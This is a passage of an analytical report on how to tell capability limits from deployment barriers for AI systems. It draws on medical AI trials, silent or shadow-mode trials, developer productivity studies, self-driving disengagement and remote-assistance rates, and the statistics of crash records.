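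If a screening programme with similar women and equipment double-reads its mammograms but does not use such a system, the reason is unlikely to be capability and more likely to be some barrier to deployment. Until recently, that barrier may have been a lack of proof. More than three years passed between the last enrolment and the final results, partly because researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear. A cautious health authority could reasonably have waited for those results, and its delay would count as a deployment limit. The inference is weaker for countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, since there is no second reading to save.

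### An accurate system and an unchanged outcome

A system can do its own step well without changing the result people care about. The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), is one such case. It analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five English hospital groups, all requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. The software, qXR, had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*.

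The software marked suspicious areas on every X-ray in both groups. On randomly chosen days it also alerted staff to abnormal X-rays so they could report on those first. The trial therefore tested the effect of reordering the queue and could not show whether having AI is better than not having it.

| Median time from X-ray | Ordinary queue | AI alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
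| To urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Only the faster reporting was statistically significant. The 13 hours saved were about 1 percent of the 46 days to diagnosis, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a saving of 10 days, so it could hardly have detected an earlier diagnosis even if the full 13 hours had been preserved through every later step. They attribute the result to hospitals' limited capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. England's recommended pathway includes a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but the median wait for a chest CT in April 2025 was 15 days.

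Some of the same researchers had run a smaller trial in which radiographers, the staff who take the images, reported X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The constraint was therefore getting patients from X-ray to CT, which a better model would barely have sped up. Under this report's definitions, that is a deployment limit, because the software can't speed up diagnosis without scanner slots and staff.

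The trial does not settle whether qXR could report X-rays alone. The software's findings differed from the human report on 30 percent of X-rays, and experts who reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements found nothing that needed action in 81 percent. However, of the 558 patients found to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software had called abnormal and the human reporter had called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, against 38 when both had called the X-ray abnormal. The human reporter alone had found an abnormality in only 22 patients. These counts are not a fair comparison of the two, because they include abnormalities of any kind and the human reporters could see the software's marks.

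### Software development

Programming has a similar gap between benchmarks and trials. Margondai and colleagues cite a gain of 67.3 percentage points in one year on SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs from real software projects. They also cite signs of leakage. Models given only a bug's description identify the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's projects than in other projects, which suggests that they memorised some of the benchmark's projects.

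Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. This does not contradict the benchmark scores, because the trial measured skilled people working with AI on projects they knew well, while the benchmarks measure models working alone on tasks with automatic checks.

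The finding was soon out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimate.

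Developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they value it, but their own estimates of its benefit are a poor substitute for a trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured productivity.

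Counts of finished code raise the same problem as faster X-ray reports, since code is only one step in the work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. He still estimates that coding tools alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

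## Running the system silently beside humans

Most randomised trials in medicine test software as an aid to a doctor, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform alone. A silent trial, which car makers call shadow mode, comes closer to measuring that and costs less. Researchers run the system on live cases in the place that would use it, record its outputs, and keep them from anyone who could act on them. Staff work as usual, so the system's mistakes harm nobody, and the researchers can compare the system with the staff on the same cases.

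### How a silent trial works

A team in Toronto tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes each step.

The system must receive live inputs, meaning data from the same machines and records, at the same moment, as in routine use. Live inputs reduce the risk of label leakage. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs such trials in pathology, the study of tissue samples. The software regularly searches a laboratory's records for eligible cases, sends each slide to the model once and logs every failure. The trial can then measure how many eligible cases the system receives, how often it fails to produce an answer, how long an answer takes and how often it is right.

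The people working beside the system must not see its outputs. In Toronto, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions from August to December 2020 while clinicians treated the children as usual. A prediction's correctness depended on whether the child eventually had surgery, so the predictions had to be hidden from clinicians, who might otherwise have operated because of them.

The model also has to stay frozen, because a score averaged over several versions doesn't measure the performance of any one of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites an argument by Rosenthal and colleagues that a fixed model is increasingly unrealistic, because AI systems keep changing after deployment. An investigator can still freeze the model for one run, then change it and run the test again on new cases.

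When the system and a person disagree, someone has to judge who was right. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests a consensus of experts, an additional laboratory test or, where available, the patient's later outcome. Experts who judge the cases should not know which answer came from the system. The researchers also need a stopping rule, which fixes in advance how many cases they will collect and what result will count as success. Without one, a team that checks the score every week might stop when the system is ahead only by chance.

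The Toronto model had scored an AUC of 0.90 on stored images. In the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys, it scored 0.50, the same as guessing, and it flagged every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right, but giving the model the age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91.

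Most of the fault lay in how the images reached the model, which is an integration problem and so a deployment limit. An investigator who had stopped at 0.50 would have blamed the model's capability. But if the model needed a similar repair at every new hospital, it would be unreliable, which would be a capability limit.

### Why agreement with people is a poor score

The simplest way to score a silent trial is to count how often the system agrees with the staff, but this can make a good system look bad. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 3 percent of cases and an AI system does so in 2 percent, and their mistakes are independent. In 10,000 cases, the expected results are:

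| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 9,506 | 194 |
| Doctor wrong | 294 | 6 |

The system and the doctor disagree in 294 + 194 = 488 cases, or about 4.9 percent. A hospital that treated the doctor's answers as correct would conclude that the system was wrong 4.9 percent of the time, more than twice its real error rate. It would also give a perfect score to a program that copied all of the doctor's answers, including the mistakes.

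If experts reviewed the 488 disagreements, they would side with the system in 294 and with the doctor in 194. The difference of 100 cases is the system's real advantage of one percentage point. The six shared mistakes don't affect this comparison, but the experts would need to check a sample of the agreed cases to estimate either error rate.

The doctor's and the system's mistakes are rarely independent, since a blurred image, for example, is hard for both. With the same error rates, they could disagree on as few as 1 percent of cases, if the doctor also made all of the system's mistakes, or as many as 5 percent, if they shared none. The disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence of which one is better.

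Small trials also make it hard to tell a real advantage from chance. In 1,000 cases, the experts would side with the system about 29 times and with the doctor about 19 times. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, so it takes thousands of cases to establish an advantage of this size.

### What hospitals have done so far

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched for such trials published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 qualified. These differed widely in terminology, reasons for running a silent trial and what they reported. Most gave technical scores such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against clinical ground truth, and those that did varied in thoroughness. An investigator who finds a published silent trial should therefore look first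 for how the researchers decided whether the system was right.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist. The review is part of Project CANAIRI, an international consortium that is writing such guidelines. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals use silent trials for more than measuring accuracy, such as choosing alert thresholds, testing how the system fits into daily work, checking whether it is fair to local patients and involving those patients in the evaluation. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. This requirement would add a step before deployment but also produce evidence that forecasters now lack for most products.

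A silent trial can also help remove a barrier to deployment. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow-mode run in England's National Health Service. The team used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety documents.

### Driving, where mistakes compound

Software doesn't change a scan by interpreting it, but each movement of a car changes what the car faces next. In shadow mode the human drives, so the software never has to deal with the results of its own choices.

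Suppose the software steers 10 centimetres too far left every second. In shadow mode the human keeps the car in its lane, so the software starts from a good position each second and its error never exceeds 10 centimetres. If the software were driving and did nothing to correct the drift, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds. Human drivers rarely get into that position, so the software would have had little chance to learn how to recover from it. *LaWanle* (2026) describes this compounding as a general weakness of software that learns by copying human drivers.

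A test is open-loop if it compares the software's plan with a recording, as shadow mode does, and closed-loop if the software's choices move the car, usually in a simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant relation between how closely a system's plan matched the human's path and how well it drove in simulation.

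Agreement with a human driver is a poor score partly because the human's path is only one of several good ones. A driver who waits behind a parked van and one who passes it safely may both be right, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. Agreement with a doctor is a poor score for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues also examined a better open-loop score, which checks whether the plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Its ranking of eight systems closely matched the simulator's, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But a very cautious system came third on this score and fifth in simulation, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

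The choice of test can also decide whether an update looks like an improvement. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained a driving system on new data in 12 different runs. The final version beat the original on the open-loop measure in 6 of the 12 runs, but did worse in closed-loop simulation in all 12. Simulated traffic is only an approximation, but a company relying on the open-loop measure alone would have approved those six updates.

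*Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that Tesla would run its software in shadow mode, in the background of customers' cars, and record when the software might have avoided or caused accidents. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped to persuade regulators with a statistically significant amount of this data, after which Tesla could let the software act. In a letter to California's motor vehicle department, which Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of cars were running features in shadow mode and that it had billions of miles of driving data, which it also used to develop the software.

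Tesla does not appear to have published the comparison Musk described. Electrek, a trade site, later wrote that the company kept posting videos of its cars driving themselves but had never shared data on its progress. By 2021 Tesla was testing a beta of its Full Self-Driving software with customers at the wheel. JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) criticised this because the customers had no training as test drivers.

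When Tesla sought approval for Full Self-Driving in Europe, it gave Swedish and Dutch regulators its own safety statistics. *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (Kirkham and Mannes) reported that independent researchers considered the figures misleading marketing. *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* (Landes, 2026) reported that the Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026 without publishing an independent analysis of its crash rate. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* still requires drivers to be ready to take over at all times.

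The missing comparison is modest evidence of a capability limit, because a company with convincing safety data would have good reason to publish it. The evidence is only modest because shadow mode could not have settled the matter. The data might show that the software would have braked before a human driver's crash, but not whether it would have crashed on the many trips that humans completed safely.

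### Weather forecasting as a positive control

A positive control tests a method on a case where it should detect an effect. Weather forecasting is a good positive control for silent trials because forecasts do not change the weather and can be checked against it within days.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to 35 countries and has long relied on a physics-based model. It also built AIFS, a machine-learning system trained on weather data going back to 1979. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIFS ran four times a day from October 2023 and became operational about 16 months later, on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.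 A version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts, to show the range of possible weather, followed in July.

This shows that a parallel run can lead quickly to adoption when a system is good and the barriers are low. ECMWF built, tested and adopted AIFS itself, so no outside buyer had to be convinced. It also kept its physics model and upgraded both in 2026, so adoption meant adding a system rather than replacing one. A hospital that wanted software to replace a radiologist would face a harder decision, so a delay of more than 16 months there would not be surprising, though a delay of ten years after a good silent trial would need another explanation.

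The run did not meet every condition of a silent trial, because ECMWF published the forecasts throughout and refined the system with its users' help. The operational version also replaced the last test version on launch day, and in August 2025 ECMWF had to release another version to correct a problem with the rain forecasts. An investigator should check that the version on sale is the one that passed the silent trial.

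### Reading the result

| Result of the silent trial | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Experts side with the staff in most disagreements | Capability limit |
| Experts side with the system at least as often, but managers leave it switched off for years | Deployment limit |
| The system is accurate, but data arrive incomplete or answers come too late | Deployment limit, unless it needs information that nobody has at that point |
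| High agreement with staff, but nobody judged the disagreements | Neither |
| In driving, the software's plan would have broken a clear rule, such as running a red light | Capability limit |
| In driving, the software's plans closely match the human's | Neither |

For a task such as reading scans, a good silent trial is one of the closest available versions of the thought experiment in which every barrier vanishes, because it measures what the software would do alone on real cases. It does not show how people would work with the software, since they never see its output. The NHS team chose shadow mode partly to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust software too readily, but this also meant its trial could not measure that bias. A silent trial also cannot establish that software saves time. It would have missed the problem in the 2004 mammogram study, where doctors took a missing prompt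 as reassurance, because those doctors would have read the scans as usual.

Researchers can fill this gap by showing the output to some staff and hiding it from others. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics, did this with AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to alert clinicians to possible problems during a visit. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool and ran it in shadow mode for the other half. The software logged the alerts the second group would have received, so Penda could compare what the two groups did in visits where the tool generated the same alerts. Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work and found that many had slow computer systems, which delayed the tool's feedback. Earlier testing had missed this problem.

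## Reading intervention, disengagement and remote-assistance rates

In a silent trial, staff do the work while the software runs in the background. Once the software does the work itself, an investigator can measure how often a person has to step in. A low rate suggests that the system can do the task, and companies usually have the figure already. However, the rate depends on which events they count, what they divide the count by and how closely anyone was supervising.

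### How to build an intervention rate

An intervention rate is the number of interventions per unit of use, such as a mile, an hour or a task. In a test car, the usual intervention is a disengagement, in which the system or the safety driver switches the car from automated to human driving. A car with nobody at the wheel can instead request remote assistance from a person elsewhere while it continues to drive itself. If that fails, someone has to retrieve the car.

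A company that removes the safety drivers from its cars will then report almost no disengagements, because nobody is in the car to take over. The cars may need as much help as before, but it now comes from a control room. Even when a company keeps counting the same kind of event, it can lower its rate without improving the car.

| Choice | How it can lower the rate |
|---|---|
| Which takeovers count | The company leaves out those it considers merely precautionary |
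| When the car sends a request | Engineers raise the level of doubt that triggers one, so the car guesses more often |
| Where the car drives | The company adds miles on easy roads |
| Miles or hours | One event an hour is one per 10 miles in slow city traffic but one per 60 miles on a freeway |
| Who supervises | A tired or trusting supervisor misses errors that a fresh one would have corrected |

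Driving more miles on easier roads can greatly reduce how often a car needs help. Suppose a car needs help once every 10 miles downtown and once every 100 miles in the suburbs. If it drives half its miles downtown, it needs help 50 + 5 = 55 times per 1,000 miles. If the company cuts downtown driving to a tenth of all miles, the figure falls to 10 + 9 = 19, a drop of 65 percent with the same car.

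A change in the mix of roads can also hide an improvement. Suppose engineers then halve the car's need for help on both kinds of road, and the company is confident enough to return to driving half its miles downtown. The rate rises from 19 to 27.5, although the car has improved. An investigator should therefore ask for the rate on each type of road, or at least the share of miles driven on each type each year.

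### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected the best-known public data of this kind. From 2014 it required companies with a testing permit to report their disengagements every year. The rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases where the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

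People soon used the reports to rank companies and to judge the whole field. *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, pointed to 124 failures in 635,868 miles for Waymo, or one per 5,128 miles, and 178 in 3,125 miles for the car parts maker Delphi, or one per 18 miles. Both figures supported the group's conclusion that the cars still needed drivers. They are weaker evidence that Waymo's car was almost 300 times better, because the companies may have been testing different things on different streets. A company that looks for its car's weaknesses will also record more failures than one that avoids them, so public rankings favor companies that run easier tests.

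The California DMV warned against comparing companies. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports that test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to 30 November 2025. That total excludes simulation, private roads and other states, so a company could find and fix its worst faults elsewhere before testing in California.

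The reports also left out most of the relevant driving, because the DMV did not require them for driving under a deployment permit, which companies need to charge passengers. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's driving between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 at 61.5 million miles, 32.3 million of them with passengers. As a system improved, more of its miles moved into commercial service and out of the data. *AB3061*, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, would have extended the reporting requirement to deployed cars, but the exemption remained.

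Even the test data were becoming harder to interpret. Of the 9 million test miles, 4.192 million were driverless. Requests for remote advice did not count as disengagements because a car stays in autonomous mode while receiving it.

### What replaced the reports

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules, which also allowed driverless trucks in the state. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a different set of measures.

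| Measure | What the company reports | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stopped in a traffic lane and could not continue until someone retrieved or drove it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The vehicle lost at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
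| Miles travelled | Total distance | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | The reports that federal rules already require | Testing and deployment |

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV said that disengagement reports had given no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. That description is broader than the old rule's definition of a disengagement, which suggests that companies could reasonably have counted differently. The DMV also recorded that the industry was united against expanding the reports and had proposed reporting system failures instead. The DMV's criticism of the old measure is sound, but the regulated companies helped choose the new one.

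The change gives the state mileage and some failure counts for commercial service, which helps in diagnosing capability. But some plain errors of judgement may no longer be counted. If a test driver stops a car from turning into a gap that is too small while all of its equipment is working, the company could argue that this was not a malfunction and leave it out.

The definition of immobilisation leaves a similar gap, because it excludes a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one call from the city's dispatchers was on hold for 53 minutes. The Assembly's paper uses the outage to illustrate immobilisation, but also notes that the cars eventually completed their trips. None of the new measures includes requests for remote advice.

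### What the companies disclosed about remote assistance

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how often people help their vehicles remotely. His office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven refused to give a figure. The trucking company Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The shuttle operator May Mobility replied that companies measure it differently, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead.

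The robotaxi developer Motional reported the share of its remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles, rather than a rate. That share fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent by 2026. The car probably did get better at passing obstacles, but the share alone cannot show this, because it would also fall if other kinds of interactions became more common. For example, 90 obstacle interactions are 90 percent of 100 total interactions but 6 percent of 1,500.

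Waymo gave the fullest answer in its letter to Markey, published with Aurora's. It called the frequency of remote-assistance requests a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. It also argued that people can learn little about the car from the raw number, because the car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

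The refusals are weak evidence either way. Competition gives every company a reason for secrecy, and all seven withheld the number although their vehicles differ widely in maturity. If Waymo's account is right, its request rate would alarm the public even if its cars drove well.

### What Waymo's staffing figures imply

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that covers more than 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 agent-hours a week (70 agents × 168 hours).

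| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent | 3,000 ÷ 70 | about 43 |
| Miles per agent-hour | 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 | about 340 |
| Rides per agent-hour | 400,000 ÷ 11,760 | about 34 |
| Agent time available per mile | 3,600 seconds ÷ 340 | about 11 seconds |

The 43 vehicles are not all moving at once. If a moving car averages 20 mph, 17 cars cover 340 miles in an hour. One agent therefore supports as much driving per hour as 17 human drivers would do, so remote assistance takes at most about 6 percent of the labour of driving those miles by hand. This is an upper limit because agents also spend time waiting, and some of the 70 belong to a team that deals with collisions, the police and towing. However, the figure leaves out the people who clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars, and Waymo describes its agents as a small part of the staff behind the fleet.

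The same figures don't show how often the cars need help, because calculating that also requires knowing how long each answer takes and how busy the agents are. The scenarios below are invented, but all fit 70 agents and 4 million miles a week.

| Time per answer | Share of the hour spent answering | Answers per agent-hour | Miles per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100% | 360 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 120 | 2.8 |
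| 30 seconds | 25% | 30 | 11 |
| 30 seconds | 5% | 6 | 57 |

The true number of requests would be higher, since the car withdraws most of them before anyone answers. Waymo's figures show that little human time goes into each mile. They don't support the conclusion the website Human Progress draws from the staffing, that the cars handle the vast majority of situations "without requesting human input".

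Staffing can also reflect the law. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, and that the Chinese company Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025, after the rule loosened. The gap between one-to-three in China and one-to-43 at Waymo would therefore partly reflect regulation. Even a perfect car would need some remote staff in California, where since July 2026 someone has had to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds.

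### The car and its helper together

Companies also differ in what their remote staff can do. Waymo's agents give advice that the car can reject. Tesla told Markey that its operators may, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that the line between advising and driving is less clear than companies suggest. He gives the example of an agent who tells the car what colour a traffic light is, and so does part of the driving without touching the controls. He concludes that the question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

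A case in Markey's report supports him. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One case cannot show how often this safeguard fails, but it shows that a remote assistant's mistake can lead a car to drive illegally.

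Koopman's test suits a forecaster who wants to know whether robotaxis can spread safely. Waymo's crash record, which covered 270 million autonomous miles when Waymo (2026) updated it in September, already reflects the cars and their human helpers together. The labour figures are better evidence of how much human work remains, and a safe service that still needs many people would be expensive to expand. At 340 miles per agent-hour, software does most of the driving work in Waymo's service, although the car alone may not do the whole task.

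Remote-assistance rates also measure a different weakness from disengagement rates. A safety driver can stop a car that is confidently making a mistake, but a remote agent normally gets a request only when the car is unsure, and an answer takes seconds, too long to prevent a collision. A car that confidently misjudged a cyclist would send no request, so a car can have a low request rate and still be dangerously overconfident.

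### Intervention outside driving

Software agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, raise the same problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use coding agents. It found that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

Taken at face value, this is evidence of a capability limit on tasks of that length. Few outside barriers apply, because OpenAI was using its own agents on its own work. Three details affect how strong the evidence is. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed despite help. An AI classifier judged the sessions, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome. And "at least one" covers both a brief change of plan by the researcher and a rescue from a serious mistake.

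The trend in this figure will also be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that its researchers are handing over longer and more complex tasks, which would push interventions up even as the agents improved. It also reports that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Someone supervising four agents at once may step in less often because they see less of what each one does.

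Clinical software has a similar measure, the override rate, or the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, but it can reveal little about how good a model is. At the University of Michigan, a clinician who judged every alert perfectly would have overridden 88 percent of those from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. With the much more accurate second version, set to catch 60 percent of cases, such a clinician would still have overridden 74 to 87 percent, depending on the hospital system. An investigator therefore also needs to know what share of cases the model catches.

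### When a falling rate is good evidence

A falling rate may mean a better system, but it may also mean easier work, a higher threshold for asking for help or, most dangerously, a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. Suppose a car makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 miles and its safety driver corrects 95. A year later, it makes 80 over the same distance, but the driver trusts it more and corrects only 50. Interventions have fallen by 47 percent and serious errors by only 20 percent, while uncorrected errors have risen from 5 to 30.

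Each explanation leaves its own trace, which an investigator can look for.

| Cause of the fall | What else to expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easier routes or tasks | The rate holds steady within each type of road or task | Ask for the rate by type, or recalculate it with a fixed mix |
| Higher threshold for asking | Hard braking, immobilisations or wrong turns rise as requests fall | Compare software versions with the same threshold |
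| Complacent supervisors | Reviewers find more errors that nobody corrected | Have a second person review a random sample of work with no interventions |
| Better system | The rate falls within each type, and other failures do not rise | All of the above |

A fall in the rate is stronger evidence that the system has reached the human standard if it survives the checks. Suppose a company only announces a lower rate. An investigator might think this 90 percent likely if the system has reached the standard and 70 percent likely if it has not, since most developers improve and most can find a favourable way to count. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which raises a 50 percent probability that the system has reached the standard to only 56 percent. A fall that survived every check might be 50 percent likely if the system has reached the standard and 10 percent likely if it has not. The ratio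 would then be 5, which would raise the probability to 83 percent.

The current rate of interventions matters as much as the trend. A car that goes from one necessary takeover every 10 miles to one every 1,000 has improved a hundredfold, but someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would still have to take over once a month. For use without a person ready to take over, that car is still limited by capability, however fast it is improving. A car that needs only occasional advice while safely stopped may be close enough to the standard that its spread depends on price and permits.

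## Working out how much operating experience can prove

A self-driving car that seldom needs help may still crash more often than a human driver, and the most direct way to check is to look at its record on the road. But serious crashes are so rare that even a long record may provide little evidence. An investigator should work out how long a record is needed to prove that a company's cars are safe before drawing conclusions from its failure to do so.

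### Miles without a failure

Let *r* be the chance of a failure, such as a death, in any one mile. A car gets through *n* miles without a failure with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, the investigator needs enough miles that a car failing at rate *r* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record:

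e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the cars would have to drive 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

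A record with no failures becomes convincing once people would have had about three failures over the same distance. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, that takes only 3.9 million miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. People would have had about one injury over that distance, so the record could not show whether the cars were better or worse than people.

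Each failure increases the operating experience needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing *k* rare, independent events when the average is *μ*, which is e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!. Adding the probabilities for *k* or fewer events shows how large *μ* must be for a count that low to have only a 5 percent chance.

| Deaths on the record | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
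|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

### Proving a 20 percent improvement

The distance needed to prove an improvement depends on how much safer the car is. For a car whose death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, some sources quote 5 billion miles and others 11 billion. Both figures come from Kalra and Paddock, and they differ in statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real improvement.

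Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer car would average 43. A Poisson count typically strays from its average by about the square root of that average, here 6.6. To rule out the human rate with 95 percent confidence, the car has to record about 43 deaths or fewer. A car that averages 43 will manage this only about half the time, so the test has 50 percent power. The full formula is

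*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + *z*) / (*H* − *λ*))²

where *λ* is the car's true rate, *H* is the human rate, and 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The term *z* is 0 for 50 percent power and 0.842 for 80 percent, which gives 5.0 billion and 11.3 billion miles respectively. The larger figure is the better one to quote, because few people would plan a trial that had an even chance of missing a real benefit. The fleet of 100 cars would need 518 years to drive it. A third figure in the same report, 8.8 billion miles, concerns estimating the car's death rate to within 20 percent.

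The mileage required depends heavily on how much safer the car is than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock put it at 215 billion miles for a car 5 percent safer. A car five times safer would average 1.3 deaths over 578 million miles and have an 87 percent chance of recording two or fewer, which is few enough to pass.

### Waymo's serious crashes and its deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company reports that on ordinary streets its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) than human drivers in the same places, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death (55 fewer).

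A fall of 55 crashes, or 94.8 percent, means that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and Waymo had 3. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of three or fewer would be below one in a billion billion. Luck cannot explain the gap, so any doubt has to be about the estimate of 58 or the count of 3.

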